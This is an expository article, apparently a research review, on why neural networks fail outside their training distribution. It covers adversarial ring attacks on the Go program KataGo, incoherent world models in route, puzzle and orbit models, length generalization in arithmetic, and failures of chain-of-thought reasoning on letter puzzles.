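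Adversarial training worked well against the attacks it included but carried over poorly to variants. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in the series, but the last one won with a smaller group inside the ring, a change that makes the position no harder for a person. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that there are many variants, because rings differ in size, number of liberties, whether the group inside can survive, and whether the ring is also racing against a group outside. Self-play explores comparable fights without rings quite thoroughly, but too little of what the network learns from them transfers to rings. The problem resembles the one CLIP had with drawings, except that here an opponent can search for variants the training missed.

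### What look-ahead repairs

The "gift" attack exploits a mistake that more search can fix. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. According to Wu, this rule almost never affects which move is right, and the same shape is usually harmless. When he switched between versions of the rule, the network's predictions in these positions did not change. The mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so a moderately larger search finds it.

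A ring can take much longer to capture. Suppose the capture is 20 moves away and there are three plausible choices at each move. That makes about 3.5 billion sequences, far more than ten million visits can cover. The search chooses which ones to explore with a formula whose P and Q both come from the network that misjudges the ring. The network's errors are correlated, so evaluating a thousand more positions helps little if it misjudges the ring in nearly all of them.

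More search by the defending network still lowered the attackers' win rates, in one case from 81% to 4%, as the table shows. But the last attacker of the nine rounds won 42% of its games against the same network even when the network used 16 times as much search. One attacker's failure at a high visit count is therefore weak evidence that the defender is safe.

### Is the network design or the training to blame?

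The transformer also lost games, so convolution cannot be the only cause. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having played against it before. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is to blame, because practising against an identical opponent may discourage exploration, but they say the problem could lie in deep learning more generally.

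*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence that self-play is not the only cause. Ju and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and had them play the original attacker from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of 720 games, while a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%. Both networks were small, so some losses may reflect general weakness. But rings are also rare in human games, and the convolutional network's losses suggest that training on games without rings is enough to produce the problem. The mixed network's lower loss rate suggests that the design affects how severe the problem is. The mixed network was not tested against a new attacker trained to beat it, which is the test the other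 defences failed.

KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and the project has also released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports that the transformer networks misread complicated fights less often. Whether a newly trained attacker could beat these new networks seems to be an open question.

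### Does a weakness count if someone had to search for it?

Rings hardly matter to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. If they appear in 0.1% of games, losing all of them would raise KataGo's loss rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. The attack also took a lot of computing power and unrestricted access to the network. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compared it to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line, and doubted that winning that way would count as beating him.

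The objection holds for positions from ordinary play, but an opponent who wants to win can choose a different distribution, with rings in every game. Image classifiers failed on shifted inputs without any such opponent, so in that respect their failures are more worrying for everyday use. Still, KataGo had the weakness before anyone looked for it, and several other programs shared it. The attacker trained only against KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. One of the researchers calculated that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 in the world, yet this attacker loses to weak amateurs.

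Finding the strategy took a lot of computation, but Pelrine could then learn it by studying the game records. Other players have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

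## Route and puzzle models that break when the path changes

KataGo's software applies the rules of Go and keeps an exact record of the board, so its network always receives the true position. A language model trained on lists of moves receives only the moves so far, and it can often predict a legal next move without working out the current position from them. This makes it hard to tell from ordinary tests whether the model keeps track of the position.

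### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections linked by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north, north-east, east". The models learned only to predict the next item in the list and never received a map.

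The researchers made three sets of routes and trained a separate model on each. The first contained 2.9 million *shortest paths* between the start and end points of real taxi rides. The second contained 31 million *noisy shortest paths*, computed after randomly lengthening the streets to mimic traffic. The third contained 91 million *random walks*, which took a random street at every intersection.

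When given pairs of origins and destinations absent from their training data, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. A valid route follows real streets and ends at the destination. The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, and it correctly identified the current intersection in over 90% of cases.

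These results suggest that the transformers had a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of a situation and how each action changes it, but legal moves are only weak evidence for one. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the columns are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

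### Same place, different place

A theorem by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, from the 1950s, suggests a better test for systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. For any two states that really differ, some sequence of actions is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be several steps long, so checking only the next step can miss the difference.

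Four junctions, A, B, C and D, lie in a row from west to east, with two-way streets between neighbours. Every trip starts at A. A driver at B or C can go either way, so the next turn alone does not distinguish B from C. A sequence of two turns can, because "east, east" is legal from B but runs off the end of the street from C.

Suppose a model trains only on trips that head straight east. It could learn to count moves and apply the rule that the street ends after three, which is correct throughout every training trip. After "east", the driver is at B and the model allows going east. After "east, east, west", the driver is also at B, but the count is three, so the model forbids it. The model therefore fails the test of *sequence compression*, which checks whether it allows the same continuations after two routes to the same state.

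The model also fails the test of *sequence distinction*, which measures whether it can tell apart routes that reach different states. "East, east, west" ends at B and "east, east, east" ends at D, but the model treats east as an invalid next move after both.

Vafa and colleagues scored the Manhattan models by comparing pairs of routes. They define the *boundary* between two routes as the set of minimal continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. A model counts as allowing a turn if it gives that turn a probability above 1%. Distinction recall is the share of the real boundary that the model also allows after the first route and forbids after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct. If two routes lead to the same state, the real boundary is empty, so the compression score is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and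 0 otherwise.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of these scores probably make the models look worse than they are. A model trained on shortest paths should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but distinction recall counts this as an error. The compression test is also strict, because a pair of routes fails if the model is inconsistent on any of 30 sampled continuations. If each continuation had 40 turns, independent inconsistencies on one turn in 1,700 would fail half the pairs. The scores also depend on the cutoff. In a smaller check, the random-walks model's compression score was 0.16 with a cutoff of 10% and 0.79 with a cutoff of 0.01%.

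### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's directions. They had each model generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then traced the routes on the real map. Whenever a route took a street that did not exist, they added the street that let the route continue correctly for longest. Even the random-walks model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets. The researchers then put random errors into correct routes at the model's own error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random slips do not seem to explain the model's errors. Its world model appeared to be *incoherent*, meaning that its directions, though mostly correct, did not fit any single map.

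The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
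| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of trips of that length would have no detours. The model's 69% success rate is roughly what we would expect if a single detour usually made the trip fail.

The model probably learned many local rules, such as "on this avenue, when heading for that neighbourhood, turn east here". These rules can give correct directions on every route that resembles the training routes. The training loss depends only on the next direction, so it does not directly penalize rules that imply different street layouts. A detour brings the trip to an ordinary intersection by a path that no shortest route would take. The rules may not cover that case, whereas someone with a street map would plan a new route from there.

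Language models available in 2024 showed a similar inconsistency on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often gave different answers about whether a further statement was allowed when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result can't be used to judge current models.

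### A puzzle one move from its solution

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example of the same problem. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random boards, solved each with the same algorithm, and trained a GPT-style model from scratch on the solutions. Each training example listed the starting board and then the moves.

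On 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the algorithm's exact moves 2,996 times. It solved two of the other four by a different route and failed on two, a success rate of 99.9%. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only needed to output the end marker. It gave its first wrong moves probabilities above 97%.

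Only about one random board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so the million training examples probably included no starting board that easy. Nearly solved boards did occur in training, because every solution passes through one just before the end, but they appeared only after a long list of moves. A program that kept track of the tiles would treat such a board the same way whether it came at the start or after many moves. This is a failure of sequence compression in which the unfamiliar input was far easier than the familiar ones.

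This result comes from only one small model in a blog post, but it shows that a model can solve 99.9% of random boards without having a procedure that works on every board.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A good world model should also help with a new task about the same situation. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

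The simulated planets moved according to Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between the sun and a planet, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output forces instead of positions. They first used the orbits of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the points. The model predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

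The researchers then fine-tuned the model on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the forces it predicted. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law all five times when it was given predictions from a simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

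The comparison shows that the model could not use its skill at predicting orbits to predict forces correctly. However, the strange formulas are not reliable evidence of laws inside the network, because a program that must fit a short expression to poor predictions is likely to return an arbitrary one, and a different one for another sample.

The researchers also tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values, which were not labeled as forces, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and companies have since replaced the models, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

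The input format may explain much of the original failure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. It had to learn during training which tokens were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that the model learned to handle its own small errors.

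What their model learned then depended on how many earlier positions it received. When it received 100, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, much like Kepler's description of the orbits, but when it received only two, its activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. Two positions are enough in principle because, over short time steps, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two.

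So transformers can represent the force, but Liu and colleagues used their knowledge of Newton's laws to choose a context of two positions. The ellipse version predicted orbits more accurately, so someone who selected a model by its prediction error would have picked the wrong one for calculating forces. The ellipse version also seems coherent, so a model can have a consistent account of its data and still lack the one that a new task needs. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force version will do better on unfamiliar orbits.

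### Networks that do represent the board

Some networks trained only on lists of moves do seem to keep track of the position. In their Manhattan paper, Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks for Othello, a game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. One network was trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. The network trained on computer-generated games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with random legal ones, 97% of the games from the computer-trained network were still fully legal, compared with 5% from the championship network.

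*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reviews further evidence. Some researchers have argued that the board positions that probes find inside an Othello network help determine its moves, and others have found that chess networks are consistent with the real game. But others who analyzed the Othello network concluded that its representation was fragmented.

A network may also represent only part of the board. In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned an Othello network to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one, so the network had apparently learned enough of the board to predict legal moves. That partial knowledge still helped with other tasks. A transformer already trained on Othello moves learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy,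 compared with 75% for one trained on that task from scratch.

The Manhattan result now looks less clear. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the inside of the random-walks model and found a "highly faithful internal map" of the streets. It argues that learning a layout and navigating it reliably are separate achievements. If so, the model produced impossible streets because it used a good map badly, which is more a failure of execution than a missing procedure. This would also fit the model's near-perfect distinction scores and its success with detours. The finding does not establish what the two shortest-path models had learned, and those were the models that failed after a few detours.

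### More varied paths

Random walks include loops, wrong turns and returns, so a model trained on them reaches each intersection in many different ways. This probably explains much of its advantage, although it was also larger than the shortest-path model and trained on about 39 times as much text. The model trained on the noisy set was just as large and had about 14 times as much text as the shortest-path model, but it handled detours no better, so more data of nearly the same kind was evidently not enough.

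Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random walks but also trained the network to predict its own next internal state. The map reconstructed from the network's routes was visibly closer to the real one, and the network handled detours better than those trained with the other objectives tested.

In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) tested varied paths more directly by adding solutions while keeping the maps the same. They fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters to guide a player across a grid to a treasure while avoiding lakes. The training set had 1,000 small maps, with the treasure at most five rows or columns away. For one test, they trained the model on these maps placed inside ten-by-ten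 grids, then moved the treasure six to nine rows or columns away.

Models trained to give only the list of moves solved at most 1% of these maps. Writing out the coordinates after each move, along with a short explanation, raised accuracy to 55%. The coordinates gave the model a written record of the current position, which the Manhattan models had to track internally. Models that imitated the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, reached 62% accuracy. When Neuhaus and colleagues added every shortest solution for each of the same 1,000 training maps, accuracy with coordinates and explanations rose from 55% to 85%.

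Fine-tuning on a narrow set of routes can also reduce accuracy. On larger maps with distant treasures, a newer model with two billion parameters solved 78% before fine-tuning and 50% after training with coordinates and explanations. A four-billion-parameter model from the same family improved from 26% to 87%, so the effect depends heavily on the starting model.

The gains also shrank when the shortest route had to double back. On larger maps whose solutions needed three of the four directions, the model trained with coordinates and explanations solved 22%. Adding every shortest solution raised this only to 26%, while adding up to five valid solutions per map raised it to 43%. Longer routes probably helped, much as random walks did in Manhattan, because they contain more backtracking than the shortest ones.

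When the route required moves in all four directions, even the model trained on A* solved only 17% of the larger maps. Training it on another 1,000 maps of this kind raised its accuracy to 55%.

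## Multiplying numbers longer than those in training

Arithmetic is a convenient test of length generalization. A researcher can make a multiplication harder just by adding digits, and can check any answer with a line of code. The pencil-and-paper method is the same at every length, so a system that has learned it from short numbers should also be able to multiply long ones.

### Long multiplication as a graph

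To work out 47 × 36 on paper, you start with 7 × 6 = 42, write 2 and carry 4. Then 4 × 6 = 24, plus the carried 4, makes 28, so the first row is 282. Two more steps of the same kind give 47 × 3 = 141, which moves one place to the left to become 1,410. The rows add up to 1,692.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents calculations like this as a *computation graph*. Each value is a node, with arrows leading to it from the values needed to compute it. For example, an arrow runs from the carried 4 to the 28, and from both rows to the total. The rows do not depend on each other, but within a row each digit depends on the carry from the digit before. A language model has to write the graph as a line of text, with each value after the ones it depends on.

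Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes 4 one-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16, plus carries and additions. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a system that does long multiplication one elementary operation at a time. Its step counts fit the formula m × (2k + 4), where k and m are the numbers of digits in the two factors, which gives 16 steps for two-digit factors and 48 for four-digit ones. If each step independently succeeded 99% of the time, the system would get 85% of the two-digit problems and 62% of the four-digit problems right.

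### GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. On pairs of three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. Accuracy fell to near zero on the largest problems.

This drop is steeper than compounding errors at a constant rate per step would produce. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 30 steps by the formula above, so an accuracy of 59% corresponds to 98.3% per step. At that rate, a model would get 29% of five-digit products right. Showing GPT-4 a few worked examples with every step written out raised its accuracy at most sizes, but accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew.

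To test whether the models had just lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication. They generated about 1.8 million problems with answers, with sizes up to three digits by three and four digits by two, and kept a fifth of them for validation and testing. GPT-3 was almost perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. In another experiment, they fine-tuned it on written-out solutions to problems of up to three digits by two. It was again almost perfect on those sizes and failed on larger ones.

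Some networks start to generalize only if training continues long after they fit their data. Dziri and colleagues therefore trained on the answers-only data for 60 passes, at a cost of $50,000, and on the written solutions for 40 passes, for another $40,000. Neither helped with larger problems. Training on every multiplication problem up to five digits by five would have taken about nine billion examples, at an estimated cost of $12 million without written solutions and $700 million with them.

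They also gave a mathematical argument that long calculations tend to fail. Suppose a model makes a new mistake at each step with probability ε, and gets from a wrong value back to the right one with probability at most c. Over many steps, its chance of being right falls to at most:

c / (c + ε)

Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny because a model could recover only by luck. With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, the limit is 9%. But a model that notices and repairs its mistakes has a much larger c, and if c is 10%, the limit rises to 91%. This makes the argument much weaker for models that can check their own work.

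### Linearized subgraph matching

Dziri and colleagues proposed that the models recognize pieces of calculations from their training data and combine them without learning the general procedure. They called this *linearized subgraph matching* because the pieces are parts of a computation graph written out as text.

Suppose a model has trained on a written solution of 47 × 63. That solution contains the rows 47 × 3 = 141 and 47 × 6 = 282, which also appear in the solution of 47 × 36, so the model can reproduce both without multiplying. Only the position of the rows and their sum, 282 + 1,410, are new, and the model may go wrong here if it has never seen a similar addition. There are only 810 possible rows that multiply a two-digit number by a nonzero digit, so a training set can easily contain them all. For four-digit numbers there are 81,000 such rows, and far too many ways of adding four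 of them for any training set to cover.

To test this, the researchers took each value in a model's written solution and searched the training data for the same value computed from the same digits in the same way. Such matches were significantly more common when the final answer was correct. But the comparison partly guarantees this result. The search used the steps the model wrote, and a wrong step such as 7 × 6 = 43 has no match in correct training data. Wrong answers would therefore have fewer matches even if the model had learned the procedure and made a mistake in applying it.

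Dziri and colleagues also tested multiplication of four-digit by two-digit numbers, which was absent from the written solutions used for training. When the final answer was right, the written steps still contained at least one error 82.3% of the time, so the answer often did not come from those steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model remembered many products from its original training text.

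Parts of the answer are also easy to guess. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, and their first digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about its first digit. The models learned such patterns, and often got the first and last digits right even when the answer as a whole was wrong.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits

Networks can fail at multiplication even when the test numbers have no more digits than the training numbers. Dziri and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 90 million multiplication problems of up to four digits by four digits, with one token per digit, and it could not solve three-digit test problems.

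In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied very small transformers to find out why they fail at multiplication. They trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers and tested it on other numbers of the same size. It got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer network did no better.

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and write a and b for the factors. Digit k of the product, cₖ, then follows from the sum of the products in its column, sₖ, and the carry from the column before, rₖ₋₁:

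sₖ = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ, over all i and j with i + j = k

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. In 47 × 36, the products in the tens column add up to 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45. Adding the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42 gives 49, so the tens digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. With four-digit factors, the thousands digit depends on ten one-digit products: four in its own column and six in lower columns, which affect it through the carry.

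Bai and colleagues' network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, then the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. It had reached a *local optimum*, where no small change to its parameters reduces the loss.

Bai and colleagues then trained a network of the same size on solutions with written steps, deleting some of the steps at each stage of training until only the question and answer remained. This network got every answer right. Its first layer computed and stored the products of pairs of digits, and its second layer retrieved the products needed for each column. The ordinary network also got every answer right, without any written steps, when they also trained it to predict the running sum. So a two-layer transformer can represent the procedure for multiplying four-digit numbers, but ordinary training did not produce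 it.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication itself requires connections between distant digits. When multiplying by hand, each step involves only two digits and a carry, so the paper attributes the difficulty to how the digits are laid out for the network. The two accounts seem compatible, since Bai and colleagues' network receives both factors as one line of tokens and has to output each digit in a single pass.

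Small language models also do badly when they have to answer at once. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five of them 16,991 multiplication problems to answer without written steps. One of the better ones, Qwen3.5-2B, got 66.6% right when neither factor had more than two digits, but only 26.5% with three-digit factors. Its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This suggests the model computes the rough size of the answer and some properties of its digits more reliably than the digits themselves. The odd-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it is probably not a general feature of transformers.

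### Why longer numbers are harder

Many transformers learn a separate code for each position in the input. If no training problem was longer than 20 tokens, the code for position 30 is untrained, and the network's response to it is more or less arbitrary. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) removed this difficulty by packing several problems into each training input and shifting them at random, so that training covered every position. On addition problems five or more tokens longer than those in training, the networks still did no better than chance.

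The network also has to align the digits. In 381 + 619, each digit of the first number is four tokens before the matching digit of the second. In a sum of two 50-digit numbers, the distance is 51. A network that has learned to look back a fixed number of tokens for each length it trained on has no rule for a new length.

Carries add a further difficulty because language models normally write the leading digit first. For example, 381 + 618 is 999, but 381 + 619 is 1,000. Changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, so the network has to work through the whole carry before it writes anything. Because long carries are rare in random sums, a network that ignores distant digits will usually still be right.

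### Short programs in the transformer's own operations

Transformers generalize to longer inputs on some tasks, and Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict which ones. They started from RASP, a programming language whose programs translate into transformer weights, with at most one layer per line. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, *RASP-L*, leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but that would be hard to train it to do. For example, a RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't divide a position by two to find the middle of the input.

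According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if two conditions hold. A short RASP-L program must solve the task at every length, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs. Counting from one number to another meets both conditions. The program finds the two endpoints, writes the first, and keeps adding one to the latest number until it reaches the second. These steps are the same however far apart the endpoints are.

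| Task | Longest training input | Test length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 60 | 150 | Nearly all correct |
| Copying, all symbols different | 40 | 50 | All correct |
| Copying, only two symbols | Various | 50 | Failed |
| Addition, usual format | Various | 5 or more tokens longer | Chance |
| Addition with letters, answer reversed | Over 40 digits | 50 digits, longest carries | Most runs perfect |
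| Addition with letters, usual order | Various | 50 digits, longest carries | Failed |
| Parity with letters and written steps | Over 35 | 50 | Most runs perfect |

Parity means deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The rows with letters show how Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to reformat addition problems. They put the same letter before matching digits, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7". The network could then match digits by their letters, which works at any length. They also reversed the answer to "b1a9", so that each carry depended only on the digits already written and the next pair. With the answer in its usual order, the RASP-L program is much longer, and the networks failed on long carries until the training data contained equal shares of short and long carries.

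Most runs of the repaired addition needed training on sums of more than 40 digits to handle 50-digit sums, which is a modest extension. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the existence of a short program predicts success, not that the networks contain the programs.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that solves the task on inputs up to length n/2 and nearly minimizes a particular measure of complexity. For tasks in a precisely defined class, the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n, provided n is large enough. C-RASP, a counting-based relative of RASP-L, can describe much of this class.

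Experiments support using C-RASP to predict length generalization. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers generalized reliably on the tested string-recognition tasks inside C-RASP, but that accuracy collapsed beyond the training length on those outside it. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because ordinary training does not follow the idealized procedure and the theorem gives no figure for "large enough". *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can compute such a figure for C-RASP as a whole.

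Zetzsche and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample. Parity restricted to strings with at most 50 relevant symbols can be expressed in C-RASP, yet transformers fail to generalize on it. They prove that the number of training examples sufficient for such a task grows at most exponentially with the limit on symbols, and at most polynomially for simple counting tasks. Exponential growth would explain the failure if that many examples are necessary, but an upper bound doesn't show that they are.

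### Remedies, and what a person has to know

The position codes can carry the same information as Zhou and colleagues' letters. If the network gives the units digits of both numbers one code and the tens digits another, matching digits share a code at any length. Training can start the numbering at random points so that the network also learns to use the codes it needs for long numbers. The method still requires someone to know which digits belong together.

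A *looped transformer* runs its input through the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer problems. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives looped solutions for copying, parity and addition, and reports better generalization to longer inputs than the baseline methods achieve. Nobody has to write out the intermediate steps, but training uses the number of steps each problem needs, and a person has to work out how that number grows with the problem's length.

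*Self-training* requires less knowledge of the task. A model trained on sums of up to ten digits might answer many eleven-digit sums. A filter removes the answers that fail some check, the model trains on the rest, and the process repeats with twelve digits. This can only work if the model already gets most slightly longer problems right, and Zhou and colleagues' networks did not do so for ordinary addition. Wrong answers that pass the check also become training data for the next round, so mistakes can build up.

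Mohsenvand's Sketchpad depends most on human knowledge of the procedure. Conventional software lays out the calculation on a grid and shows a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, three cells at a time. The model outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation, which the software records. There are only 2,446 possible views, and the model was right on 12 of them before fine-tuning and all of them afterward. Mohsenvand proves that a model that is right on every view must also be right on numbers of any length, as long as the software presents the steps correctly.

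He also proves that testing can't give the same assurance when each step can read all the earlier ones, as in a chain of thought. For any finite set of tests, he constructs a network that passes all of them but makes a mistake on a longer problem. The proof does not show that any real model fails in this way.

### What frontier models achieve

More reasoning made some 2025 models much better at multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 20.6% to 42.2%. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of up to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy still fell well below 100%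 for every model except one that could run code.

Mohsenvand tested newer models on October 31, 2026, giving them 20 problems at each length and up to 32,768 tokens per answer, including reasoning. He mentions no tools in his description of the set-up, but does not explicitly say they were off. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 | Sums, 1,000 | Products, 10 digits | Products, 15 | Products, 20 |
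|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

Many of the failures happened because the model ran out of output tokens, including all 17 of gpt-oss-120b's failures on 20-digit products and 8 of Gemini's 11 on the longest sums. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed, they gave complete but wrong answers that looked just like correct ones. With so few problems, small differences between models mean little, and even a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86%.

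Sketchpad's step formula gives 880 steps for a 20-digit product and only 301 for a 300-digit sum. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless got all 40 products right but only 37 of the 40 sums. The errors may come more from losing track of position in a very long string of digits than from the number of operations, though three errors are little evidence.

There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the frontier models cannot have memorized these products and must use some procedure that works on unfamiliar numbers. It is unclear from this whether they can multiply numbers longer than those in their training, because the companies do not publish how long those numbers were.

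## Small letter puzzles that test whether written-out reasoning transfers

In August 2025, Zhao and colleagues tested small language models on a set of letter puzzles called DataAlchemy and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning becomes a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) used similar puzzles, called Atom-Task. After training on three-step chains, the model in that study could solve most nine-step chains. The two results seem to conflict, probably in large part because the models saw different things in training.

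### Two operations on four letters

DataAlchemy's main experiments use two operations. A *shift* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. A *rotation* moves the first letter to the end. Shifting APPLE gives NCCYR, and rotating that gives CCYRN. Shifting APPLE twice gives APPLE again, because the alphabet has 26 letters.

The puzzles in the main experiments had four letters and two operations. The prompt listed the letters and then a label for each operation. The model first wrote the string that resulted from the first operation, along with the label of the second operation. This step contained everything the model needed to work out the final string, which it wrote next.

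Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested them on other pairs. In the table, an answer counts as correct only if the written step and the final string are both exactly right.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, shift | Shift, shift | 100% |
| The other three pairs | Shift, shift | 0.01% |
| Shift, rotate | Shift, shift | 0% |
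| Rotate, rotate | Shift, shift | 0% |
| Strings of four letters | Strings of two, three, five or six letters | 0% |

Other changes were just as damaging. Models trained on two-operation puzzles failed on puzzles with one operation or three. Models trained on the letters A to M failed on strings made from N to Z, and putting known letters in new orders also reduced accuracy to zero.

### A correct step followed by the wrong operation

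The 0.01% in the second row is the most interesting result, because those models had practised shifting as both the first and the second operation. Their written steps were right every time. Given AAAD and two shifts, one model correctly wrote NNNQ and the label for another shift. It then rotated NNNQ to NNQN instead of shifting it to AAAD.

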